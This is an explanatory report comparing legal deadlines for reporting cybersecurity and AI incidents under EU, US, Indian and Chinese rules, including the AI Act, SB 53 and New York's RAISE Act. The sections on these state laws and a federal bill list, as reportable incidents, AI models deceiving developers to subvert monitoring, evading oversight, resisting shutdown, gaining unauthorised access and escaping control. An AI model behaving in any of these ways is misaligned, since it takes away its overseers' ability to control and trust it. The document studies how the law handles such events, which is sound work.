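# Incident-reporting and shutdown deadlines compared with the speed of automated harm

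## What is an incident-reporting deadline, and what do the cybersecurity rules set?

An incident-reporting deadline is the time a company has by law to tell an authority or the public about a serious failure or attack. Such deadlines are common in cybersecurity and data-protection law, and since 2024 legislators have extended them to AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives the provider of a high-risk AI system up to 15 days to report most kinds of serious incident, and up to 10 days if someone has died.

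Automated systems can cause harm on a much shorter time scale. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian 5.6 seconds after its sensors first registered her. No report could have reached anyone before the crash was over. The AI Act did not exist then, and it leaves car safety mostly to other laws, so this example serves only to compare time scales.

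### Reporting an incident and stopping it

A reporting duty is a legal duty to tell an authority or the public about an incident within a set time. A stopping duty is a legal duty to halt or limit a harmful process, with or without a deadline. People easily confuse the two because both are called "incident response" and a company that handles an incident well will normally both report it and act to stop or limit the harm.

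The time limit is the period that the law allows, and it means little without the starting event from which it is counted. A 24-hour limit that starts when an intrusion begins can expire months before one that starts when the victim notices it.

Stopping time is a measurement and not a legal term. It is the time from the first harmful action to the moment the harmful actions cease, and it has three parts:

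stopping time = time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the decision

Suppose a bank's payment software starts sending every payment twice at 9:00. An alarm goes off at 9:20, a manager orders a halt at 9:50, and the last duplicate payment leaves at 10:00, so the stopping time is 60 minutes. If the law also requires a report within 24 hours of becoming aware, the report is due at 9:20 the next morning. If the manager instead waits until 18:00 to order the halt, the stopping time grows to more than nine hours and the losses grow with it, but the report is still due at 9:20 the next morning. The bank meets its reporting duty in full if it sends the report by then.

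Most incident-response laws set a deadline in hours or days only for reporting. The EU's main cybersecurity directive also requires organizations to contain incidents, but sets no time limit for doing so. The US rule for listed companies doesn't require containment. When the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted it in 2023, the agency wrote that the new rules "only require disclosures—not changes to risk management practices".

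### NIS2: 24 hours, 72 hours, one month

NIS2 is the European Union's cybersecurity directive of 2022. It covers public and private bodies in the sectors listed in its two annexes, including energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, if they are at least medium-sized, which in EU terms means roughly 50 employees or more. It applies regardless of size to telecoms providers, domain-name registries, trust service providers (companies that issue electronic signatures and certificates), central government bodies and any company that is a country's only provider of an essential service. It excludes public bodies that work in defence, national security or law enforcement. The directive divides the bodies it covers into "essential" and "important" entities, but Article 23, which contains the reporting duty, binds both groups.

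The NIS2 annexes do not list AI developers as such, but a developer is covered if it also runs a listed service, such as cloud computing or a data centre. Even then, some AI failures may not count as incidents, which NIS2 defines as events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that network and information systems provide. A ransomware attack fits this definition, and so does a software agent that deletes a customer's database. An AI system that runs normally while causing losses to outsiders fits less clearly, at least for the company that operates it.

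Companies must report only significant incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe operational disruption of the company's services, financial loss for the company, or considerable material or non-material damage to other people or organisations. The duty can therefore begin before any damage has occurred. For cloud, data-centre and some other digital providers, a Commission implementing regulation of October 2024 sets numerical thresholds. These include a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, and a complete outage of a cloud service for more than 30 minutes. Companies may voluntarily report a "near miss", which is an event they prevented.

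Reporting then has three steps. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident, the entity must send an early warning to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another authority the country has chosen. How much the entity must know to count as "aware" is a separate question. The early warning can be very short. Where applicable, the entity must indicate whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. It can report the cause, extent and countermeasures later.

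The incident notification is due within 72 hours of the company becoming aware of the incident, so a company that took the full 24 hours to send its early warning has 48 left. The notification updates the early warning and adds a first assessment of severity and impact. It also includes any available indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that others can use to recognise the same attack. Trust service providers have only 24 hours to send this notification.

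The final report is due one month after the entity submits the incident notification, so an entity that uses each period in full has about 33 days from becoming aware of the incident. The report must describe the incident in detail, including its severity and impact, any cross-border impact, the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered it, and the countermeasures taken and under way. The CSIRT may ask for status updates in the meantime. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the entity files a progress report instead, then submits the final report within a month of handling the incident. Article 23 does not treat an incident lasting longer than a month as a breach in itself.

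The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines are outer limits, since the entity must act "without undue delay and in any event within" them. Article 23 also requires the CSIRT to send initial feedback, where possible within 24 hours of the early warning, and advice on limiting the damage if the entity asks for it. An entity that sends its warning at the last permitted moment may therefore hear nothing until 48 hours after it became aware of the incident. Where public awareness is necessary to prevent or deal with an incident, the authority may inform the public or require the entity to do so.

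NIS2 sets out the duty to end an incident separately, in Article 21. Entities must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks and to prevent or minimise the impact of incidents. These measures must include incident handling, which EU law defines to include containing an incident. Article 21 sets no time limit for containment, so an authority that thought a company had been too slow would have to argue that its measures were inadequate given the state of the art, the cost, and the company's size and exposure to risk.

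NIS2 is a directive, so it applies to companies through national laws, which may be stricter. Governments had until October 2024 to pass these laws. Luxembourg's act is dated 5 May 2026, more than 18 months late. The national regulator, ILR, now instructs companies in *Incident notification under NIS 2* to report within the first 24 hours. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, cautions in its one-page summary of the three reporting periods that member states can define specific details, which may vary.

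### One portal for many reports

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sums up the aim for incident reports as "report once, share many". A company would file through a single entry point, which would pass the report to each authority entitled to it. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six regimes that the entry point would serve: NIS2, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Operational Resilience Act for finance (DORA), the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's rules on critical entities and on electronic identification.

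The portal would change where companies send their NIS2 notifications, but not the triggers, contents or deadlines in Article 23, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The only notable deadline change is for personal data, where the proposal would extend the limit for GDPR reports from 72 hours to 96. Bird & Bird welcomes this extension in *Digital Omnibus package*.

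Several EU governments have resisted the portal. On 5 March 2026, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) presented a joint position of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden to the other delegations. According to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, several member states reject a single entry point managed by ENISA because it is complex and could endanger information systems and national security. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, proposed a compromise in which ENISA would set up an information point on reporting, and more than a dozen countries supported it. The dispute is about where reports should go, not when they are due, so companies in December 2026 still work to the 2022 deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and one month.

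On 26 May 2026, the member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common templates for NIS2 reports (European Commission, *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting*, 2026). The Commission plans to make them compulsory in all member states through an implementing act. For now, a company with a cross-border incident will fill in more uniform fields but must still send separate notifications through separate national portals (Ropes & Gray, *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates*).

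### Form 8-K, Item 1.05: four business days

NIS2 reports go to security authorities, who may keep them confidential, while the main American rule requires public reports for investors. US-listed companies use the SEC's Form 8-K to announce important events between their periodic reports. In July 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to the form to cover material cybersecurity incidents, which are roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important. Foreign companies follow a looser rule. They furnish on Form 6-K what they have already disclosed abroad, to a stock exchange or to their shareholders, as the securities lawyer Lynn (2023) notes.

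A company must file within four business days of determining that an incident is material. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk* stresses that the period does not start when the company discovers the incident. Gerding (2024), then head of the SEC division that oversees company filings, reminded companies that they must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay". That requirement applies even if a company has already disclosed the incident under Item 8.01, the heading for voluntary announcements, which has no deadline.

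The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact, or reasonably likely material impact, on the company, including its finances. It focuses on consequences for the business and needs little technical detail. If some of this information is not yet available, the company says so in the filing and adds it later in an amendment. The amendment is due within four business days after the company determines the missing information or the information becomes available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). River Financial Corp, for example, filed under Item 1.05 on 25 June 2026 and then amended the filing three times, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide to the rule.

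Four business days usually come to six calendar days. Under the counting rule in WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023), a law firm's guide, day one is the first business day after the event. A company that decides on a Monday must file by Friday. If it decides on any other weekday, the period includes a weekend, so a company that decides on a Tuesday has until the following Monday. A federal holiday adds a day: a decision on Thursday 3 September 2026, just before Labor Day, led to a deadline on Thursday 10 September, a week later. The SEC treats a filing as made on a given day if its submission begins by 17:30 Eastern time. A company that decides at 9:00 on a Tuesday therefore has 152.5 hours, more than six times the 24 hours that NIS2 allows for an early warning. Once the SEC's system accepts the document, anyone can read it within seconds.

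A company may delay disclosure for up to 30 days if the Attorney General determines that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The Attorney General can extend the delay by another 30 days and, in extraordinary national-security cases, by a further 60. Beyond that, Lynn explains, the SEC would have to grant relief by a special order. Under the Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023), the Attorney General must act within the same four business days, so the company has to send its request, with a concise account of the supporting facts, well before they run out. If the Attorney General refuses or does not answer in time, the company must file on the original date. Separately, some telecoms companies may wait longer when a breach involves customer data covered by Federal Communications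 Commission rules.

The rules reduce the consequences of missing the deadline. A company that does so keeps its right to use Form S-3, the short form for issuing new securities, and a limited safe harbour protects it from one kind of securities-fraud claim over the missing report.

The SEC also considered letting companies disclose incidents in quarterly or annual reports, which would have cost them less and given them more time to work out the financial effects. It rejected this option because share prices would have taken longer to reflect an incident, and because other companies under similar threat and customers whose data had leaked would also have learned of it later. So the SEC did think faster disclosure offered some protection, but as a side effect of informing investors.

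### The campaign to withdraw Item 1.05

Banks and brokers have asked the SEC, in a joint petition on its website, to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) reports that five trade associations repeated the request on 10 April 2026: the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute, the securities-industry association SIFMA, the Independent Community Bankers of America and the Institute of International Bankers. They were responding to a request for comments from the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, who wants to reduce the burden on public companies. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that the older framework already deals adequately with material cyber incidents, through voluntary announcements under Item 8.01 and through periodic reports.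 If the SEC agreed, the deadline of four business days would be removed, and companies would again decide when to disclose within the general disclosure rules.

The SEC has so far focused on other rules. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) describes the spring 2026 proposals to let companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, simplify filer categories, make securities offerings easier, and withdraw the climate disclosure rules. A further proposal from the SEC (2026), dated 13 November, covers executive and director pay. None of these would withdraw Item 1.05, which suggests that it still applies in December 2026.

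### Other cybersecurity periods

Many other rules set their own reporting deadlines. The table lists six that an AI or cloud company is likely to face. None of these deadlines limits how long the incident itself may continue.

| Rule | Who must report | Time limit | Starting event |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 (EU) | Organisations that control personal data | 72 hours, where feasible | Becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
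| DORA and its reporting standards (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | First notice: 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours from awareness. Interim report: 72 hours after the first notice. Final report: one month after the interim report | Classifying the incident as major |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (EU, since 11 September 2026) | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Early warning: 24 hours. Notification: 72 hours. Final report: 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or one month after the notification of an incident | Becoming aware of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident |
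| CIRCIA (US) | Larger or especially important companies in critical infrastructure | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that the incident has occurred; making the payment |
| CERT-In directions of 2022 (India) | Service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies | 6 hours | Noticing the incident or hearing of it from others |
| Incident-reporting measures of 2025 (China) | Operators of critical information infrastructure | 1 hour (4 hours for most other operators) | An incident of at least "relatively major" grade |

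Unlike the other five, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) does not require companies to report until a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, takes effect. Congress fixed the act's two reporting periods in 2022 but left the details to CISA.

One incident can start several of these periods at once. For example, a listed American company that runs a cloud service in the EU and India might discover at 10:00 on a Tuesday that an intruder is copying customers' personal data. Leaving time zones aside, its report to the Indian authority is due at 16:00 that day, and its early warning under NIS2 is due at 10:00 on Wednesday. The NIS2 incident notification and the GDPR report are both due at 10:00 on Friday. If the company concludes on Friday afternoon that the incident is material, it must tell investors by the following Thursday, nine days after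 the discovery. The final NIS2 report is due about three weeks after that. The early deadlines are the same whether the company cut the intruder off at 10:05 on Tuesday or the copying is still going on.

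## How long do AI laws give a developer to report an incident?

AI laws mostly give companies longer to report than cybersecurity rules do. The EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law both allow 15 days for most incidents, while NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The EU shortens the limit to two days for the most serious cases, and the three American states shorten it to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

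As of December 2026, most of these limits do not bind anyone. The developer of a very capable model must report incidents under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, and under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's 15-day limit for high-risk systems will have little or no practical effect before December 2027.

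### High-risk AI systems in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report incidents. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A system is generally high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit or deciding which emergency call gets an ambulance first. AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices, can also be high-risk.

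The duty applies to serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) sets out the definition: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
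- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes this broad. In the Commission's view, an AI system's wrong medical analysis counts even if the patient was harmed only after a doctor acted on it. It can also count if a bank refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment.

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires a provider to report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due in any case within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident. A provider that learns of an incident on 1 March and traces it to its system on 4 March must therefore report straight away and may not wait until 16 March.

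If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause, and within 10 days at the latest. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people in several member states. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices had already set limits of 15, 10 and two days, depending on how serious the incident is.

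A provider that does not yet know enough for a complete report may send an incomplete one and finish it later. After reporting, it must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If changing the system during the investigation could make the causes harder to establish, the provider must inform the authorities first.

Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, which must notify the Commission immediately. Since July 2026, some go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office has sole authority over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. A model developer that sells a recruitment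 tool based on its own model therefore reports to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds a similar tool on someone else's model reports to a national authority.

Other reporting rules partly replace Article 73 in some sectors. If a provider of an Annex III system already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Latham & Watkins note that the Commission's draft guidance treats NIS2 as such a law for critical infrastructure. A provider covered by NIS2 would then report a disrupted power grid under that directive's 24-hour and 72-hour limits instead of the AI Act's two-day limit. AI in medical devices has a similar exception.

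The Act gives a smaller role to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or bank. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's duties under Article 73. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. Where the limit is two days, a deployer that waits the full 24 hours may have only a day left to write the report.

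### When Article 73 takes effect

The start date of Article 73's reporting duty is easy to misread because the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the position shortly before the AI Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that general date for the duty. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). This set of amendments is separate from the Digital Omnibus that proposes the single reporting portal.

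The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, along with most of the duties attached to those systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 was not postponed and has applied since August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that identify those systems are not yet in effect. This seems to mean that nobody has to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

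Orrick notes that an Annex III system already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A credit-scoring system that a company launches in November 2027 and leaves unchanged might therefore never be subject to the 15-day limit. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

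The official guidance is also unfinished. Article 73 required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one aim of reporting as an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns early. Later in November, the Commission's Omnibus proposal listed the guidance as still under preparation, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version since. Companies can use the draft to plan, but its details, including the 24-hour test for an unreachable provider, could still change.

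### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting rule for general-purpose models (such as those behind chatbots) with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The rule can apply to a model even if no product that uses it is high-risk.

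Article 55 contains no number of hours or days. The numbers are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory sends its first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
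- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

These periods match those in Article 73, except for the five-day limit, which Article 73 does not include. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites the two-day and five-day limits in describing the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was to blame, even without proof.

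The Code requires more than Article 73 does after the first report. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, a company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If a developer discovers an incident on 1 February 2027 and resolves it on 1 April, its final report is due by 31 May, 119 days after discovery. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and the root cause. Signatories must also check sources such as media reports and incident databases for incidents they did not discover themselves, and give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents.

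A developer that has not signed the Code only has to report an incident "without undue delay". To penalise a late report, the Commission would have to argue that the delay was undue in the circumstances. It could cite the Code as evidence of what the industry considers feasible, but the developer could answer that it never agreed to the Code's deadlines.

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine these providers began a year later. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has published a separate reporting template for these models, which, according to act legal, states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI has already told the AI Office about a July 2026 security incident.

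### California: 15 days, or 24 hours

California was the first American state to require incident reports from frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The law covers any company that trains, or has begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. A covered company whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties.

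SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents and defines four kinds. The Illinois law adopts the same list, and its wording is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

1. "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
2. harm that occurs because a "catastrophic risk" has become reality
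3. "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition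 excludes risks from information that people can easily find elsewhere and from lawful federal government activity.

This is much narrower than the EU's "serious incident", for which a single death or serious damage to property can be enough. For example, a signatory of the EU Code must report a serious theft of model weights within five days, but under California's first heading a theft counts only if someone is hurt or killed.

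A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to disclose it. Under the provision, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the developer must make this urgent disclosure to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so a developer has to work out in advance whom it would call. The 15-day limit still applies to an incident that threatens only money or data, even if the losses are growing quickly.

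The report can be brief. It covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to a confidential online portal. The state's public-records law does not apply to developers' incident reports, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

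A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. A 2026 proposal in California would shorten the 15-day limit.

### New York and Illinois: 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought much of the law into line with California's SB 53 but kept a shorter reporting period of 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days. For an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states set a limit of 24 hours.

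New York's RAISE Act creates an office to receive incident reports within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, all frontier developers must report, but the office's enforcement powers are aimed at the large ones. New York and California now define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

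Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a developer must report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It must do so within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a "reasonable belief" that the incident has happened, so it cannot wait until it is certain. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the limit is again 24 hours, and the developer must disclose the incident to a suitable law-enforcement or public safety authority.

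The March amendments lowered New York's threshold for a catastrophic risk from the original bill's 100 people to 50, but Levi and colleagues still give the old figure.

Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, some of the heavier duties start a year later, including publishing a safety framework and getting an annual independent audit, but the reporting section has no later start date. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the maximum penalty in both states is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to report breaks the law but does not face this fine.

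Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer their models across the whole country. The shortest reporting deadline is likely to be the standard, since a developer that has already written reports for the faster states has little reason to delay the remaining one. Suppose a developer confirms a critical safety incident at noon on Monday 11 January 2027, with no one in immediate danger. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on Thursday 14 January, and its report to California is due by 26 January.

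### Bills in Congress

No U.S. federal law specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give them seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, starting when they know or reasonably believe that "reportable activity" has occurred. The Secretary would have to set a shorter deadline for anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill does not suggest how short.

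The bill allows more time than New York and Illinois do, but it covers far more events, including some that hurt nobody. A developer would have to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, unless the behaviour appeared only in a test designed to provoke it. It would also have to report attempts to steal model weights that had a credible chance of success, and some newly discovered capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Near misses would count if only luck, or someone outside the company, had prevented serious harm.

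To encourage candour, the bill would largely prevent courts and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. They could still use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. The penalty for a violation would be up to $2 million, and each further day the violation continued would count as a separate offence.

If H.R. 9477 passed, the reporting duty would start only after the Commerce Department decided which models and developers it covers, which could take up to 180 days. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026 with a single sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

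The California Republican Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a broader bill, followed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It uses California's four categories of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control of the model, would qualify.

### Penalties and periods compared

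The maximum penalties differ far more than the reporting periods do. In the EU, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or €600 million. In California, the same company would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the penalty for a report filed 30 days late could reach $60 million.

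The table converts the limits to hours and lists them from shortest to longest. It omits developers under Article 55 that have not signed the Code, because they have no fixed limit.

| Rule | Incident | Time limit | Hours | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) and Illinois act | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 | From 1 January 2027 |
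| Code of Practice (EU) | Critical-infrastructure disruption | 2 days | 48 | Voluntary, in use |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Critical-infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | 2 days | 48 | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| RAISE Act and Illinois act | Other critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 120 | Voluntary, in use |
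| AI Incident Reporting Act (US) | Reportable activity | 7 days | 168 | Bill |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | 240 | Voluntary, in use |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | 240 | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 360 | In force |
| Code of Practice | Other serious incidents | 15 days | 360 | Voluntary, in use |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | 360 | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
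| Code of Practice | Updates on an unresolved incident | Every 4 weeks | 672 | Voluntary, in use |
| Code of Practice | Final report | 60 days after resolution | 1,440 | Voluntary, in use |

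## When does the time limit start to run, and when does it never start?

Each of these time limits starts when the company that must report learns or decides something, not when the harm happens. The trigger may be, for example, learning that an incident has happened, concluding that an AI system probably caused it, or deciding that investors would want to know. A company can therefore cause damage in March, find out in June and still report on time. If it never finds out, or if the event falls outside the legal definition, the time limit never starts.

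### Awareness

Under NIS2, the time limit starts when a company becomes aware of a significant incident. The directive doesn't define "aware", but the preamble to the Commission's implementing regulation of October 2024, which covers cloud, data-centre and some other digital providers, explains the term. A provider that notices a suspicious event, or hears of one from a customer or the press, must make a timely assessment. It is considered aware once this first assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. Europe's data-protection authorities use the same phrase for the GDPR's 72-hour limit, and they allow a short investigation before the period begins. Neither the regulation nor the authorities' guidance sets a number of hours for this initial inquiry.

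The EU's guidance on medical devices is stricter. It treats a manufacturer as aware as soon as the first employee or representative receives information, such as a complaint, about a potentially serious incident. This could matter for AI because the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 bases its examples of serious harm to health on the medical-device guidance. If the final version also used this test of awareness, a customer's email to a support desk could start the 15-day time limit before any engineer had looked into it.

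The two tests can give starting dates several days apart. In September 2026 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, about a weakness in one of its websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The email arrived at 2:42 on Thursday 10 September, the agency's security team first saw it at 14:12 on Friday, and the team confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. NIS2 doesn't bind an Australian agency. But if a 24-hour limit like the one for its early warning had applied, it would have started by Friday under the medical-device test, and possibly not until Tuesday under the test of reasonable certainty.

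Under Article 73, timing also depends on cause, because a likely link between the AI system and the harm triggers the duty to report immediately. Under the draft guidance, the outer limit of 15 days runs from awareness of the serious incident. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, says the periods start only when the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and sees at least a likely link to its system. The definition gives this reading some support, because an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm. A provider that knows about an injury but has no reason to connect it with its system is therefore arguably not yet aware of a serious incident.

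Under the draft guidance, a provider that cannot tell within two days whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible should send an initial report anyway. A provider can also become aware of an incident through someone else's report. Suppose a power company reports a severe disruption under NIS2, and the maker of its AI control system learns of the report and that the system caused the disruption. The maker should then also treat the disruption as a serious incident, provided it is irreversible.

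### Discovery and materiality

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but does not define that word. The text on Counsel Stack lets a developer amend its report if it discovers more after filing, which suggests that it can file before it knows everything about the incident. A developer could still argue that it had discovered only odd behaviour, not yet an incident that met the definition. Illinois leaves less room for this argument, since its 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

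The SEC's limit of four business days starts when the company itself decides that the incident is material. Under a 1976 Supreme Court test, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. This is partly a judgement about reputation, customers and possible lawsuits, so a company may know every technical detail of an intrusion and still not have decided.

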